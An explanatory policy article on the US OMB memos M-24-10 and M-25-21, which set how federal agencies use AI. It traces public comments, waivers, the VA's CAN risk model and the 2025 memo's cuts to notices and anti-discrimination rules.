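# Reactions to the US Office of Management and Budget's memos on federal agencies' use of AI

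## What the memos require of federal agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the White House office that carries out the president's policies for running the US government internally. Besides its work on the budget, it issues memos that tell federal agencies how to buy and use technology. Two of these memos have governed agencies' own use of artificial intelligence. OMB issued the first, M-24-10, on March 28, 2024, under President Biden, and replaced it with M-25-21 on April 3, 2025, under President Trump.

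Both memos impose much the same requirements. Agencies must identify the AI uses that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, apply a set of safeguards to them, and stop using any AI that falls short unless a senior official grants an exception. They must also publish a list of the AI they use. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) found this continuity more striking than anything the new administration changed. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist, contributed to M-24-10 while working in the Biden White House, so she has some interest in its survival. But the texts of the two memos support what she and Andrew Selbst, a law professor, wrote about the basic requirements.

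### OMB's authority and its limits

Congress has twice told OMB to write this guidance. The AI in Government Act of 2020 called for a memo to agencies, written with public input, that would deal with bias and other unintended consequences of government AI. When no memo had appeared two years later, Congress essentially repeated the instruction in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 and told OMB to draw on Executive Order 13960, which Trump had signed in December 2020. That order set out nine principles for government AI, including that it be accurate, understandable and regularly monitored, and started the practice of listing AI uses. Neither Biden nor Trump has rescinded it.

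The safeguards came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which directed OMB to set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and, in Executive Order 14179, gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10. But the two Acts were still law, so OMB could not withdraw the memo without replacing it.

Agencies must follow the memos because agencies are part of the executive branch and because Congress required the guidance. The statutory definition of "agency" includes independent regulators, which the executive orders had left out. The Federal Reserve, for instance, publishes its *AI Use Case Inventory* on a page that cites the 2020 Act and M-25-21 as the basis for it.

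OMB states in the same footnote in both memos that they govern only agencies' own use of AI and create no rights or obligations for the public. The memos therefore don't apply to a bank that scores its customers with a risk model. They will affect a company that sells a similar model to an agency through its contract, because OMB's companion memos on buying AI refer back to the same safeguards. Neither memo gives people harmed by an agency's software a new right they can enforce in court, so enforcement is left to the agencies and OMB.

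Both memos also exclude AI that is part of a national security system, a legally defined class of government information systems. Intelligence agencies do not have to apply the safeguards, and the Defense Department does not have to list its AI uses individually. The memos exclude most research too.

### Timeline

- November 1, 2023: OMB releases a draft, two days after Biden signs Executive Order 14110. In OMB's *Request for Comments on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2023), it asks eight questions, among them which uses to add to or remove from the protected categories. Comments close on December 5.
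- March 28, 2024: OMB issues M-24-10.
- September 24, 2024: OMB issues M-24-18, the companion memo on buying AI.
- December 1, 2024: agencies must have the M-24-10 safeguards in place.
- January 23, 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14179, with its 60-day deadline for revising both memos.
- April 3, 2025: OMB issues M-25-21 and M-25-22, which replace the memos on use and on buying. The White House announces them on April 7.
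- April 3, 2026: agencies must have the M-25-21 safeguards in place.

Agencies had the new text before the public announcement. On April 4, Charles Worthington of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) told colleagues in an email that the policy "retains many of the same requirements as the old memo," in slimmed-down form. The ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group, has published the email.

### Which uses fall in the protected categories

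VA is a good example of how the rules work in practice because it held most of the AI uses that agencies classified as safety- or rights-impacting in 2024, according to Nextgov's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies' safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025). One of its tools, the Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score, estimates how likely a patient is to be hospitalized or die within 90 days. VA runs CAN every week on the more than five million veterans in its primary care system, according to *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025).

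CAN is a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that long predates the present boom in AI. The model takes facts about a patient (age band, pulse, blood test results, recent hospital admissions), multiplies each by a fixed coefficient, and adds up the results. It then turns the sum, *s*, into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A sum of −3.2, for example, gives a risk of about 4 percent, which is close to the average for these patients. VA then ranks everyone from 0 to 99.

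Both memos define AI using a 2018 defense law that covers, among other things, systems that learn from data. OMB added that "no system should be considered too simple" to qualify, but it excluded programs that only follow rules written by people. For example, a program that applied a VA doctor's rule to flag every patient over 80 with two recent admissions would not count. The VA's CAN model does count, because its coefficients come from patient records. Friedler and Selbst give it as their example of a simple model with serious consequences.

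An agency next determines whether the use falls in a protected category. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (M-24-10, 2024) set out two such categories. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) merged them into one.

| Category | What the AI's output must do | What it must affect |
|---|---|---|
| Rights-impacting (M-24-10) | Serve as "a principal basis for a decision or action" about a specific person or entity, with a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect | Civil rights, civil liberties or privacy; equal opportunities, as in housing, credit or jobs; access to critical government resources or services |
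| Safety-impacting (M-24-10) | Produce an action, or serve as "a principal basis for a decision," that could significantly affect safety | Human life or well-being; climate or environment; critical infrastructure; strategic assets |
| High-impact (M-25-21) | Serve as "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect | Civil rights, civil liberties or privacy; access to education, housing, credit, jobs and other programs; critical government resources or services; health and safety; critical infrastructure or public safety; strategic assets |

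All three definitions depend mainly on the phrase "principal basis," which OMB never defined. The wording is "*a* principal basis," so an output can be one of several. OMB wrote in M-25-21 that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so having a human make the final decision does not determine whether a use qualifies. But OMB also noted that AI can be part of a high-impact process without being high-impact itself, if the decision is really based on something else.

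To make the judgment easier, OMB listed purposes for which it presumes that AI belongs in a protected category. Under M-24-10, the presumption applied when AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity, a lower bar than the definition itself. Under M-25-21, it applies when AI "serves as a principal basis" for the decision. Read literally, this means the agency must make that judgment before the presumption can help. An official who decides that a listed use is not high-impact must still send a written explanation to the Chief AI Officer, who oversees AI at the agency.

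CAN's purpose is on both memos' lists, as health-risk assessments and "flagging patients for interventions" in M-24-10 and as patient risk assessment in M-25-21. VA therefore begins with a presumption against it, and whether it could rebut that presumption depends on how its staff use the score. VA has an argument if a nurse reads the score alongside a full chart and often sets it aside, but very little of one if a score of 90 by itself decides who gets extra care. Kolla and colleagues report that VA uses CAN in managing the care of large groups of patients, and that several of its operations use a cutoff at the 90th percentile. A fixed cutoff would make the presumption harder to rebut.

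### Safeguards, waivers and the duty to stop

M-25-21 sets out seven safeguards, which OMB calls "minimum practices." Applied to CAN, they would roughly require VA to test the model in conditions close to real use before relying on it, and to write an impact assessment covering its purpose and expected benefit, the data, the likely effects on privacy and civil rights, and the costs. The assessment would have to mention that age is among the inputs, since age is a protected characteristic under federal discrimination law. Someone at VA who did not work on the model would review the assessment, and a named official would sign to accept the risk. VA would then have to monitor the model, train the people who use it, keep suitable human oversight, offer human review and appeal where appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public.

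M-24-10 was longer, with nine practices for both safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI and six more for rights-impacting AI alone, including a duty to tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them.

The list includes monitoring because a test before launch cannot catch changes that come later, as CAN shows. Kolla and colleagues applied the unchanged formula to records from several years. Among veterans whom the model placed in the top tenth for risk at the end of 2016, about 18 in 100 were hospitalized or died within 90 days, compared with about 14 in 100 for the 2020 scores. The false positive rate rose by only about a third of a percentage point, but across five million patients that meant about 18,000 more people wrongly marked as high-risk. The patients and their use of health care had changed, mostly during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the researchers found no significant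 decline in performance before then.

If VA cannot complete one of the practices, its Chief AI Officer can waive that practice for that particular use. Both memos set the same test. The officer must find in writing, after a risk assessment of the specific system, either that following the practice would on balance leave people less safe or their rights less secure, or that it would be "an unacceptable impediment" to the agency's critical work. VA might argue, for example, that switching CAN off until an independent review was finished would leave clinics with no way to find their sickest patients. The officer cannot delegate the decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days, and must recertify the waiver every year. The agency must also publish a summary of the decision and the reasons for it, as far as the law allows.

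Without a waiver, the agency must stop using the AI until it complies. Under M-24-10, an agency could ask OMB for up to one extra year to comply. Under M-25-21, small, short pilot programs are exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies them. VA's press secretary told Military Times that the department discontinues any high-impact use it cannot bring into compliance.

### The inventory and the Chief AI Officer

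Whatever the agency decides, it should list the use in its inventory of AI uses, which it sends to OMB and posts online each year. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counted 3,611 uses across 56 agencies in the 2025 inventories, up from 1,757 the year before. VA alone reported 367 and classed 215 of them as high-impact.

OMB continued to ask agencies about risk under the new memo, at least for high-impact AI already in full use. Friedler and Selbst had been unsure whether it would. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies must state whether they have tested such a system, assessed its impact, had it independently reviewed and set up an appeal process. They can report 20 everyday uses, such as drafting documents or transcribing meetings, in bulk, unless one of them is high-impact. They can withhold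 an entry if disclosure would conflict with the law, but not to avoid embarrassment. Agencies report on themselves, and most of the answers about safeguards are multiple choice, so an entry is better evidence of what an agency claims than of what it did.

The Chief AI Officer is responsible for all this. Every agency had to name one within 60 days of each memo, and at the largest agencies the person must be a senior executive. An existing official, such as the chief information officer, can take on the role. Larger agencies must also have a governance board, and agencies that use AI must publish a plan for complying. The Department of Veterans Affairs (2025), in its plan for M-24-10, described oversight subcommittees in several of its regional health networks and an ethics toolkit for assessing risks. Under both presidents, the officer's duties have been in tension, because the same person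 promotes AI within the agency and decides when a safeguard can be waived.

### Who responded, and what they had at stake

Civil rights and civil liberties groups represent people whom an agency's software might deny a benefit, flag for fraud or identify in a crowd. Because the memos give those people no enforceable rights, the groups had good reason to worry about how easily an agency could exempt itself from the requirements. Software vendors, contractors and their trade associations wanted predictable rules for selling AI to the government. They would also have to supply much of the testing and data documentation, so the breadth of the memos' categories directly affected their costs. Former officials, including Friedler, were judging work that they or their colleagues had done, and they knew how it came about. Law firms that advise contractors wrote mostly for clients who needed to know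 what agencies would soon ask of them.

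## The 2024 memo: too broad for some, too many exemptions for others

OMB received 208 written submissions on the draft of M-24-10. It published its answers with the final memo, in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). The document lists the main complaints and OMB's decision on each, but doesn't name who made them. Readers have to compare each group's requests with the final wording to work out whose arguments succeeded.

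### Praise for a binding rule

Most of the critics began by praising the draft. The Policing Project (2023), a center at New York University's law school that works on police accountability, called it "a giant step in the right direction." It especially liked that agencies would have to comply, document what they had done, and stop using AI that fell short. It hoped state and local police would copy the framework. It cited the Justice Department's most recent list of AI uses as evidence of what happened under looser rules. The list was one page long and had a single entry, an FBI system for analyzing crime tips. It left out facial recognition, which the FBI had used for almost a decade.

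Upturn (2023), a nonprofit that studies technology and discrimination, called the requirement to test AI for unequal effects a "landmark effort" and thought states and businesses might follow it. Its best example was the models that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses to choose people for tax audits. The IRS does not systematically collect taxpayers' race, so researchers estimated it from their names and locations. A model that predicted whether someone had underreported at all picked a disproportionate number of Black and lower-income taxpayers. When the researchers had the model predict how much money people had failed to report, the audits shifted toward richer and whiter taxpayers. The researchers could not have measured the racial disparity without the estimates of race.

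### Were the categories too broad?

Trade associations thought OMB's draft would apply extra safeguards to far too many uses of AI. The Information Technology Industry Council wrote that OMB was "defining virtually all applications as high-risk," according to Nextgov/FCW's *Experts warn that OMB's AI guidance could slow federal adoption*. The US Chamber of Commerce and the Software and Information Industry Association also expected the safeguards to cover low-risk tools, and BSA, the Software Alliance, complained that the threshold was unclear. Ross Nodurft, who runs the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a group of government contractors, told a House subcommittee that vague definitions would make officials afraid to approve AI. An OMB spokesperson replied that the draft reserved the extra safeguards for uses that posed "a meaningful risk."

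The associations' "virtually all" was an exaggeration. Even under the draft, a use counted as rights-impacting only if it had a legal, material or similarly significant effect on someone's rights. Software that tidies up internal emails would not qualify. But the associations were right that the wording was broad. An AI output needed only to be "a basis" for a decision, and OMB's list of presumed rights-impacting uses included decisions about "government benefits or services" without defining the phrase. Stanford RegLab (2023), which works with agencies on data science, pointed out that the phrase could cover campsite permits and the price a postal clerk charges for a package.

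The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, had the opposite worry. CDT (2023) argued that people are bad at spotting risky AI, and cited a study in which graduate-level computer scientists misjudged who a system might harm and how. It also quoted NASA's inspector general, who found that staff relied on their own understanding of the term "AI" when reporting its use. If officials can't agree on what AI is, they will probably struggle to decide which AI systems threaten people's rights. CDT wanted OMB to keep every item on the list, add examples and set up a working group to help agencies classify their systems.

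On the definitions, OMB moved toward its critics in the first camp. The changes closely track what Stanford RegLab had proposed:

| Provision | Draft | Stanford RegLab's proposal | M-24-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the AI's output in a decision | "a basis" | "the principal basis" | "a principal basis" |
| Test for uses on the presumed list | "control or meaningfully influence" | "control or substantially influence" | "control or significantly influence" |

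OMB wrote "a" instead of "the," so agencies cannot argue that a risk score falls outside the rules because it is only the second most important factor.

OMB also added some uses to the list and removed others. It refused to make the list exhaustive because agencies do too many different things and the risk depends on context. It also turned down a system of high, limited and low risk tiers, like the one in the European Union's AI Act, and described its own approach as more streamlined. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) had identified a drawback of this simpler approach in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2023). Uses just outside the categories faced none of the many safeguards required for uses inside them, so agencies and vendors had an incentive to argue that theirs were outside. EPIC wanted a basic impact assessment for all AI. OMB did not adopt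 one, but it promised to share templates and examples through a council of Chief AI Officers, which is close to the help that CDT had requested.

The other question about breadth was how simple a program could be and still count as AI. The ACLU (2023) described a system that Idaho had used to set Medicaid benefits, which cut some people's support by more than 30 percent without explanation. When the ACLU's Idaho affiliate won access to it in court, the system turned out to be a set of formulas in an Excel spreadsheet. The ACLU asked OMB to state explicitly that no system was too simple to qualify, and OMB did. But OMB kept the exclusion for rules written by people, and Idaho's staff had "just brainstormed" the models behind their spreadsheet, so the memo might still not have covered a similar one at a federal agency.

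### The Postal Service's digit reader

Stanford RegLab's letter deserves more attention than the trade associations' comments, because its six signatories had little to sell and knew government from the inside. They included Daniel Ho, the law professor who directs the lab; Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court; and a 30-year veteran of the Social Security Administration. Writing as individuals, they supported the draft's main ideas, including real-world testing and Chief AI Officers, but feared that its procedures would stop agencies from fixing systems that already worked badly.

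One of their examples was the Postal Service, which began using machines to read digits in 1965. Because mail delivery is a government service and the machines influence where letters go, the draft, read literally, might classify them as rights-impacting. The Postal Service would then have to let people opt out and have a human read the digits instead. In testimony that Nextgov/FCW quoted, Ho said this would mean "hiring thousands of employees just to read digits."

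The group called the example extreme. An agency could also have rebutted the presumption by documenting why the digit reader did not affect anyone's rights. But Stanford RegLab doubted that officials would use such options, since whoever signs an exemption gets blamed if something goes wrong. The letter mentions a case from Pahlka's work in which modern GPS satellites ended up with outdated software because someone had mistaken a passing example in a policy document for a requirement.

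Stanford RegLab thought it made little sense to notify every Social Security claimant of each AI tool and let them refuse it. The agency might use AI to digitize documents, search or summarize a file, decide the order in which judges hear cases, or check a draft ruling for mistakes, and in all of these uses a human still decides the claim. The IRS, meanwhile, still had people typing in the digits from paper tax returns and had built up a backlog of 10.2 million.

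This distinction between scanning a document and deciding a claim is sensible, but software that only handles documents can still affect the outcome of a claim. A summary that leaves out a key medical record can cause a disability claim to fail even though a judge signs the decision. EPIC gave the example of software that writes notices to people applying for benefits. The software decides nothing, but someone who gets a wrong or late notice may miss the deadline to appeal. OMB took a similar view when it rejected a request to make the safeguards part of the government's central security approval for cloud software. It noted that a tool that summarizes text needs different testing for news articles than for veterans' benefit applications.

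Stanford RegLab also gave figures on how existing systems perform. Before the pandemic, 97 percent of unemployment insurance applicants were paid on time, but the share fell below 60 percent during the pandemic. Human decisions about food stamp eligibility contained errors 44 percent of the time. These numbers are a good reason to compare AI with the present system instead of with perfection. But they are less relevant to the memo than they seem, because states decide who gets unemployment insurance and food stamps, and OMB's rules cover only federal agencies.

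### What OMB changed to reduce the burden

OMB gave commenters who worried about burden much of what they wanted. Agencies could use their existing appeals processes, as Stanford RegLab had requested. They still had to offer opt-outs, but only "where practicable," and OMB described exceptions for AI used solely against fraud or cyberattacks, or in a criminal investigation. None of those exceptions covers the Postal Service's digit reader, so to avoid offering an opt-out, the Postal Service would have had to rely on the word "practicable" or on the narrower definition.

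The draft had also told agencies to consider dropping an AI system "in the event of negative feedback" from affected groups. Stanford RegLab worried that a single complaint could trigger this, and joked about the IRS having to consult tax cheats. OMB clarified that an agency had to stop using the AI only if it concluded, after assessing the feedback, that the AI would do more harm than good. In fraud and police work, agencies could consult a representative group instead of the people under investigation. The ACLU had asked for a stronger rule requiring agencies to publish the feedback and explain what they did about it, but OMB announced no such change.

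Civil rights groups got less of what they wanted on testing for discrimination. Many agencies don't know the race or sex of the people they serve. In one review that both CDT and Stanford RegLab cited, 21 of 25 agencies reported serious problems with demographic data. Upturn therefore wanted OMB to make agencies collect or estimate the data unless a specific law stood in the way and no other method would work. Some commenters objected to collecting more data because of privacy concerns. OMB adjusted the memo to focus on data that agencies could readily access. The revised memo probably wouldn't have required the IRS to run the test that Upturn had cited as a model.

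Vendors got a smaller concession. Some commenters said documenting huge training datasets would be infeasible and could expose trade secrets. They wanted agencies to look at a system's outputs instead. OMB pointed out that the memo would accept "sufficient descriptive information," but it kept the questions about vendors' data because flawed training data leads to flawed performance.

OMB moved the deadline for the safeguards from August 1 to December 1, 2024. Commenters had noted that the August deadline would require agencies to comply before OMB issued its separate rules on buying AI, which were due in September.

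### Waivers

The civil liberties groups agreed most on waivers, which let an agency's own Chief AI Officer exempt an AI use from a safeguard. Upturn warned that if officers took a broad view of what counted as an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations, "this exception would swallow the rule." The ACLU wanted OMB to define the phrase and exclude the ordinary difficulty of shutting down a harmful system. The Policing Project observed that police tend to regard everything they do as critical, and asked that a civil rights office or OMB also be required to approve waivers. CDT argued that an agency's own delays should not justify a waiver, citing administrative law cases in which courts refused to let agencies skip public comment on new rules merely to meet their own efficiency goals.

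Upturn also questioned the other ground for a waiver, that following a safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, because it could hardly see how testing and documentation would do that. This objection overlooks the duty to stop using a tool that doesn't comply. As with VA's CAN score, switching a tool off until the tests are done could cause harm.

Nine groups, including the ACLU, EPIC and Upturn, combined their demands in CDT's *Priorities for Office of Management & Budget Memorandum*. They wanted a strong presumption against waivers, some safeguards that no one could waive, OMB review, time limits and annual checks. OMB agreed to make officers recertify each waiver every year and publish a summary with the reasons. But it kept the draft's test for granting waivers and left the decision with the same officers, so waivers would be no harder to grant.

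Stanford RegLab expected agency officials to be too timid to exempt harmless tools, while the civil liberties groups expected the same officials to exempt dangerous ones freely. Both could be right about different agencies, because a benefits office that fears bad press has different incentives from a police agency that wants to keep its methods secret.

### National security, policing and the states

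The draft exempted AI used as part of a national security system. The ACLU objected that this exemption covered some of the government's gravest decisions, including whom to surveil and whom to put on a watchlist. It also objected that the alternative rules OMB pointed to were mostly statements of principle. The Defense Department's toolkit for responsible AI, for instance, was voluntary.

EPIC proposed a narrower fix, asking OMB to look at each use of a system separately. The State Department keeps a huge database of visa and passport records, which is linked to its facial recognition system and accessible to intelligence agencies. The legal definition of a national security system includes any information system whose use "involves intelligence activities," so the department might claim that the whole database was exempt. Under EPIC's proposal, the safeguards would apply when a consular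 officer used facial recognition on a visa applicant, but not when the National Security Agency searched the same photos.

OMB replied that it had to exclude national security systems because President Biden's executive order said the guidance "shall not apply" to AI used as a component of one, and promised a separate memorandum on the subject. OMB added that federal law limits which systems qualify and that agencies should not apply the label lightly. This is a good answer to those who wanted the exclusion removed but a weak one to EPIC, which had proposed keeping the exclusion and telling agencies how to read it. OMB also did not take up the ACLU's fallback request that agencies report which systems they had labeled this way and why.

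Agencies could also leave "sensitive law enforcement" information out of their public inventories. The Policing Project argued that they should almost never need to withhold an entry, because an inventory describes what a tool does and reveals nothing about a particular investigation. OMB declined to tighten the inventory rules, citing existing limits on what agencies may publish. But it did expand the list of uses presumed to need safeguards, adding the use of biometrics to identify suspects and to pick individuals out of a crowd in public places. The change made it harder for agencies to avoid the safeguards on facial recognition but did not help the public learn when agencies were using it.

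The memo also did not cover AI that states and cities buy with federal money. Idaho's Medicaid spreadsheet was one example. CDT cited another, in which public housing authorities used federal safety grants to buy surveillance cameras, then used the cameras to monitor and discipline tenants. OMB replied that the statutes and the executive order were about agencies' own use of AI. It only encouraged agencies to consider the safeguards when setting criteria for grants.

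### Bans and enforcement

EPIC asked OMB to prohibit several uses outright, including emotion recognition and facial recognition that searches for one person among many. It argued that testing can't fix emotion recognition because there is no reliable link between people's expressions and what they feel. Other commenters wanted to ban predictive policing. OMB refused to ban any use because, it said, the memo already told agencies not to use AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks. The agency that wants a tool would assess it, so this rule would have the same result as a ban on emotion recognition only if EPIC is right and the agency's assessment is honest.

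The groups doubted that agencies would police themselves. EPIC had sued the FBI, the Commerce Department and the Postal Service over privacy assessments, which Congress has required since 2002. It said many agencies still failed to publish them, and it wanted OMB to make budget approvals depend on compliance. The Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, wanted an independent oversight body. OMB said it had other ways to supervise agencies and would not commit in advance to particular penalties.

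### The ACLU on the final memo

The ACLU responded on the day OMB issued M-24-10. It praised the "appropriately broad scope" of the presumed uses, which suggests that it had no major objection to the narrower definitions, and it welcomed the new transparency about waivers. Cody Venzke, its senior policy counsel, called the memo "an important step, but only a step." The ACLU's complaints were about national security systems, the exception for sensitive law enforcement information, and state agencies that receive federal funds. It had raised all three issues in December, and OMB had not changed what agencies were required to do on any of them.

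## The 2025 replacement: were the safeguards weakened?

President Trump's order gave OMB until late March 2025 to revise M-24-10, and several groups wrote to say what they wanted OMB to keep or cut. By that month, the ACLU was defending the memo, which it had called "only a step" a year earlier.

### What each side asked for

On March 6, thirteen groups wrote to OMB's director, Russell Vought. They included EPIC and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil rights organizations. In the letter, the ACLU's *Executive Order 14179 of January 23, 2025, and Memorandum M-24-10* (2025), they asked OMB to keep the public inventories, the notices to people affected by AI, and the minimum practices. They made the case in Trump's own terms, pointing out that his 2020 order had started the inventories and called for AI whose benefits "significantly outweigh the risks,"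 and arguing that harmful AI wastes taxpayers' money. They also argued that federal law mandates these provisions. The law does mandate the inventories, and Congress did tell OMB to address discrimination, but the passages they cited don't mention notices or opt-outs.

The same day, the Federation of American Scientists (2025), a science policy nonprofit, and 16 other organizations, including CDT, asked only that the inventories stay as detailed as they had been in 2024. To appeal to a business-minded administration, they added that inventories show vendors what agencies need.

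On March 12, the software trade association BSA (2025) asked OMB to limit the safeguards to uses with the most significant impact on people's lives, simplify impact assessments, and base everything on one consensus framework for managing risk. It also asked OMB to revise M-24-18, the memo on buying AI, to stop making vendors disclose sensitive proprietary information, narrow the duty to report incidents, and drop a rule that vendors meet performance standards before releasing a new version. BSA thought this last rule delayed improvements.

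The Federation of American Scientists got most of what it wanted. OMB kept the inventories and the questions about the risks of high-impact AI, though it let agencies report everyday uses in bulk. BSA also got much of what it wanted, though not a single framework. OMB shortened the impact assessments and the list of uses presumed to be high-impact, did not require incident reporting in the new procurement memo, and only encouraged agencies to hold new versions to performance standards. OMB kept most of the general safeguards the ACLU's group wanted but dropped several protections for individuals. These outcomes don't prove that the groups' letters influenced OMB, since the administration already wanted less paperwork.

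### The case for continuity

The Brookings Institution, a think tank, argued in *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) that OMB had reinforced the Biden-era system instead of dismantling it. Agencies still had to test high-impact AI, assess its impact, monitor it, and shut it down if it did not comply. Brookings thought the continuity would reassure agencies that had hired experts and set up oversight, because those efforts would remain useful under later presidents.

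Friedler and Selbst reached a similar conclusion, though Friedler had contributed to M-24-10. They gave several reasons for the continuity besides the two statutes. Some of the same people were involved, including Lynne Parker, who worked on AI policy in the White House under Trump, then Biden, then Trump again. OMB had also put a lot of work into the original memo and its public comment period, which officials would not have wanted to repeat.

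Friedler and Selbst argue that OMB kept much of the old memo mainly because any large organization with general principles for AI needs an "intermediate instrument," a document that turns those principles into tasks. An official who hears that AI must be "accountable" still has to know whom to appoint and what to test. But this only explains why OMB needed some memo, not why it kept so much of the old one. Their comparison with Canada shows that there were other options. Canadian departments fill in a questionnaire that gives each system a risk score, and higher scores require more procedures and more senior sign-off.

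Brookings also made the new memo look better than it was. It presented the public disclosure of waivers as new, but OMB had already required it in M-24-10. Brookings noted that OMB had dropped some uses from the presumed list, but did not mention the removal of the notices and the opt-out or the changes on discrimination, which make up most of the case against the memo.

| Provision | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
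|---|---|---|
| Notice of an adverse decision involving AI | Required for rights-impacting AI | No requirement |
| Notice to people using a service that relies on AI | Required if the AI is likely to affect them | No requirement |
| Choice of a human instead of AI | "Where practicable," for rights-impacting AI | Only in pilot programs, "when possible" |
| Human review and appeal | "Where practicable," for rights-impacting AI | "When appropriate," for all high-impact AI |
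| Benefits and risks | No use unless benefits "meaningfully outweigh" risks | Agency documents expected benefits and potential impacts |
| Comparison of performance across demographic groups | Required for rights-impacting AI | No explicit requirement |
| Human review of AI in use | At least once a year | "Periodic," "where feasible" |
| Public summary of waivers | Required | Required |
| Duty to stop non-compliant AI | Yes | Yes |

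### Notices and opt-outs

Suppose an agency rejects someone's benefit claim because its AI software marked the claim as fraudulent. Under M-24-10, the agency had to tell the claimant that its use of AI had led to the decision, how to contact the agency, and whether they could appeal. Under M-25-21, the claimant should still have access to human review and an appeal "when appropriate," but the agency no longer has to mention the AI. A claimant who doesn't know that software flagged their claim will find it hard to argue that the software was wrong.

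Other laws fill part of this gap. OMB noted in 2024 that its safeguards added to existing duties to notify people, such as those that constitutional due process can impose. But an agency may be able to meet those duties by explaining why it rejected the claim, without saying how it came to suspect fraud.

The loss of the opt-out matters less, because agencies already had several ways to avoid offering a human alternative. OMB had made exceptions for fraud and criminal investigations, and had let Chief AI Officers waive the opt-out if it would cause the agency "undue hardship."

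Friedler and Selbst read the two cuts together as a move away from individual rights and toward risk regulation, in which an agency has to reduce the overall chance of harm but owes less to any particular person. They see the same trend in AI laws elsewhere, including the European Union's. But merging the two categories extended one protection. M-24-10 required human review only for rights-impacting AI, while M-25-21 also requires it, where appropriate, for AI that affects only safety.

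### Discrimination

M-24-10 required agencies to consider whether a model could use other facts about people as proxies for race, age or another protected characteristic, and to compare how well it worked for different groups. Agencies then had to reduce any disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or "harmful bias," or that made the government's treatment of people less equitable.

In M-25-21, OMB asks for much less than in the previous memo and no longer uses the words "equity" and "bias." The impact assessment must describe any information about protected groups in the data, as well as planned measures against harms "such as unlawful discrimination." Agencies must also watch for effects that may violate civil rights law.

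Some of the changes could be ordinary editing. Friedler and Selbst put M-24-10 at about 14,700 words and M-25-21 at about 9,700, and they think the drafters wanted a shorter document for its own sake. One passage of M-24-10 ordered agencies to monitor their AI, and another ordered them to monitor it for discrimination. The second order could look redundant once OMB had merged the categories. M-24-10 was also the first memo of its kind, so it had to explain things agencies might know by 2025. For example, OMB cut a line telling agencies to show that AI suited a task better than the alternatives, but still asks them to compare AI with their existing processes. Friedler and Selbst could not tell whether OMB meant that cut to change anything.

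On discrimination, they concluded that OMB probably did mean to weaken the rules. A small edit elsewhere supports this conclusion. Both memos list ways AI can create risk. M-24-10 included outputs that "are discriminatory or have a discriminatory effect," which M-25-21 changed to outputs that "discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic." The new phrase omits "effect" but is one word longer, so OMB didn't remove the word to save space.

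The word matters because of disparate impact, discrimination shown by unequal effects on a protected group, without proof of intent. Trump declared in Executive Order 14281, signed later in April 2025, that this doctrine "violates our Constitution." Friedler and Selbst say this plainly misdescribes current law, but agency officials work for the president and will be reluctant to contradict him. Friedler and Selbst also consider disparate impact much more important for AI than intentional discrimination.

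For example, one type of IRS audit model that Upturn described in 2023 produced a racial disparity, but the IRS had no systematic data on race, so intent would have been hard to show. Under M-24-10, an agency that found such a disparity had to deal with it if it was harmful or inequitable, even if it was legal. Under M-25-21, an official who accepts the president's view of the law could decide there is nothing to fix.

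OMB may also have done less than Congress asked. The AI in Government Act calls for guidance on "any discriminatory impact or bias" against protected groups, as the ACLU and its allies had reminded Vought. OMB cites the Act in M-25-21 but says there that it aims to mitigate "unlawful discrimination."

The Leadership Conference made a broader complaint in *New Trump Administration AI Guidance Leaves Civil Rights Behind*, where Mariah Wildgen wrote that the memo was strong in some areas but left out "critical language around explicit civil rights enforcement and transparency." Wildgen is right that OMB removed most of the explicit instructions on civil rights, although M-25-21 still mentions the subject repeatedly. Without those instructions, an agency can more easily claim to have done enough. Her point about transparency is true of the notices to individuals but less so of the inventories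 and waiver summaries, which OMB kept.

### Which uses get the safeguards, and who decides

OMB also shortened the list of uses it presumes need safeguards. Friedler and Selbst noted that it had dropped election systems and a wide range of uses in education. Brookings noted that it had also dropped copying a person's likeness without consent. In its letter, the ACLU had named eight kinds of use on the 2024 list that affect fundamental rights. OMB kept three: limiting protected speech, risk assessment and facial recognition in law enforcement, and decisions about jobs, though now only federal jobs. It kept part of a fourth, on housing. It removed detecting emotions, copying a likeness, monitoring students, and making recommendations about child custody.

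These cuts are less drastic than they look, because the list only creates a presumption and the definition of high-impact AI still covers access to education, housing, credit and jobs. Some entries may never have mattered much, since federal agencies rarely decide custody cases or screen tenants for private landlords. But agencies could well want software that claims to detect emotions or deception, such as in interviews. EPIC asked OMB to ban emotion recognition in 2023, and OMB no longer presumes that it needs safeguards. OMB also stopped naming decisions about "who is subject to a financial audit," the purpose of the IRS models.

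A less noticed change may matter more, because it affects every use on the list. Under M-24-10, only the Chief AI Officer could exempt a listed use from the safeguards, and had to base the decision on a written risk assessment of that system and report it to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, "an appropriate agency official" can decide and notify the Chief AI Officer in writing, and the officer gives the decision to OMB on request. The Chief AI Officer can overrule the official, and the agency must still publish a summary, but the manager who wants the tool could now be the one who decides. In 2026, the Federation of American Scientists accurately described the new approach as "more flexible" and "agency-driven." It is most flexible at the step that determines whether any safeguards apply.

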